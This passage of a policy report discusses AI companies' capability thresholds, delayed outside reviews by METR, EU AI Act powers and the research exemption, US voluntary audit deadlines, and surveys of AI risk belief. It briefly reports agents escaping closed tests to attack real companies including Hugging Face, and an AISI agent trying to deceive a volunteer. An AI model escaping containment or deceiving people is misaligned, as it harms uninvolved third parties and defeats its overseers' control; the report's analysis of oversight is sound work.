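| EU powers over general-purpose AI | Allow inspections, market restrictions and fines | Mainly once a model is on the market |
| US voluntary commitments | Call for safety teams, auditors and internal controls | Depends on standards due in January 2027 |

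### Company thresholds

A capability threshold is a company's promise to put certain safeguards in place before continuing if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. The circular problem in testing remains unless the company acts on a cautious estimate, as OpenAI did with Astra in August, even though a threshold seems to grant freedom only after the company has the evidence.

The thresholds are also hard to apply when tests become too easy. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning models score too well for the tests to distinguish between them. Anthropic then has to rely more on judgement, and METR's disagreement about the early-warning threshold shows that informed people can judge the same models differently. A company can also change its own rules, as Anthropic did when it updated its thresholds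 for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons during the period the report covers.

Independent checks come even later. METR's first review appeared more than three months after the mid-July date to which Anthropic's assessment applied, and outsiders learned what METR thought of the argument only after the models had been in use for months. Anthropic does review a model before using it internally, so it makes some decisions beforehand.

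Anthropic once promised to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was acceptable, but later dropped that promise. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticizes this decision in a list reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He also objects that Anthropic's separate compliance framework contains no binding rules on the use of models inside the company. Such rules matter because a model may get access to a company's code and computers long before any customer can use it.

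Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He argues more broadly that a careful company can raise standards across the industry, and that it has far more influence when its models are among the best. It could lose that influence during a long pause. But the same argument would apply whenever a threshold became burdensome to respect, so outsiders cannot know in advance which promises the company would keep. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with some safety decisions that required sacrifices, but doubts that its approach would be enough if the underlying problems are harder than the company assumes.

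### European and American rules

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web (August 2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. These powers give companies a reason to be careful before a model goes on sale, even though officials will mostly use them afterward.

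The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened in internal tests, which the Act may not cover. The Next Web (October 2026), in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, described some lawyers' argument that the Act's research exemption applies to such tests. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models.

The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A company can argue that it planned a closed laboratory test and that the agents' escape did not change what kind of test it was, but a regulator can answer that agents attacking real companies are operating in real-world conditions, whatever their developer intended. Some of the agents also ran on commercial models, and the exclusion fits those models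 less well if customers were already using them.

If the companies' reading prevails, the Act would regulate models least at the stage when developers know least about them and may give them the most freedom. But under a broad reading, heavy rules on every experiment could discourage the tests that reveal danger. The Commission may soon have to take a position. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that it plans to open formal investigations of both companies as early as December.

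The United States has relied on voluntary promises. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed on September 29. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, so the accord is not limited to AI that surpasses people.

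The new standards could require a company to examine an agent's abilities and permissions before it expands them. If they require only periodic audits, most problems will be found only after the expansion. An outside auditor would still learn more than the public does now, but a voluntary agreement doesn't settle what happens when a company rejects the auditor's findings.

### What researchers and the public believe

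*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, covering 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. One group was asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and their median answer was 5%. Another group, asked about the same outcome caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", gave a median answer of 10%.

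The second outcome is only one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. The difference probably comes from the wording, which prompted the second group to think about a particular danger. The researchers also answered in 2023, before today's agents existed, and about 85% of those invited did not complete the survey. The results are good evidence that many specialists took the danger seriously, but they don't measure the danger itself, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check the estimates against.

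Recent polls show widespread concern about AI among Americans. In an AP-NORC poll of US adults (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both parties chose "too fast". A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (reported by Our World in Data in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, November 2026).

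These questions were not about autonomy. Someone might think AI is developing too fast because of jobs or electricity bills and still be happy to let an agent manage their calendar. Like the researchers' estimates, the answers measure belief rather than risk. The Quinnipiac figure also combines people who are very worried with people who are somewhat worried, and someone can be concerned about an event they consider unlikely.

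Public belief is still relevant to who should decide. Neither the staff of Hugging Face nor the volunteer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive had agreed to take part in a test. A company can estimate how likely its agents are to harm such people, but it can't tell from that estimate whether they would accept the risk.
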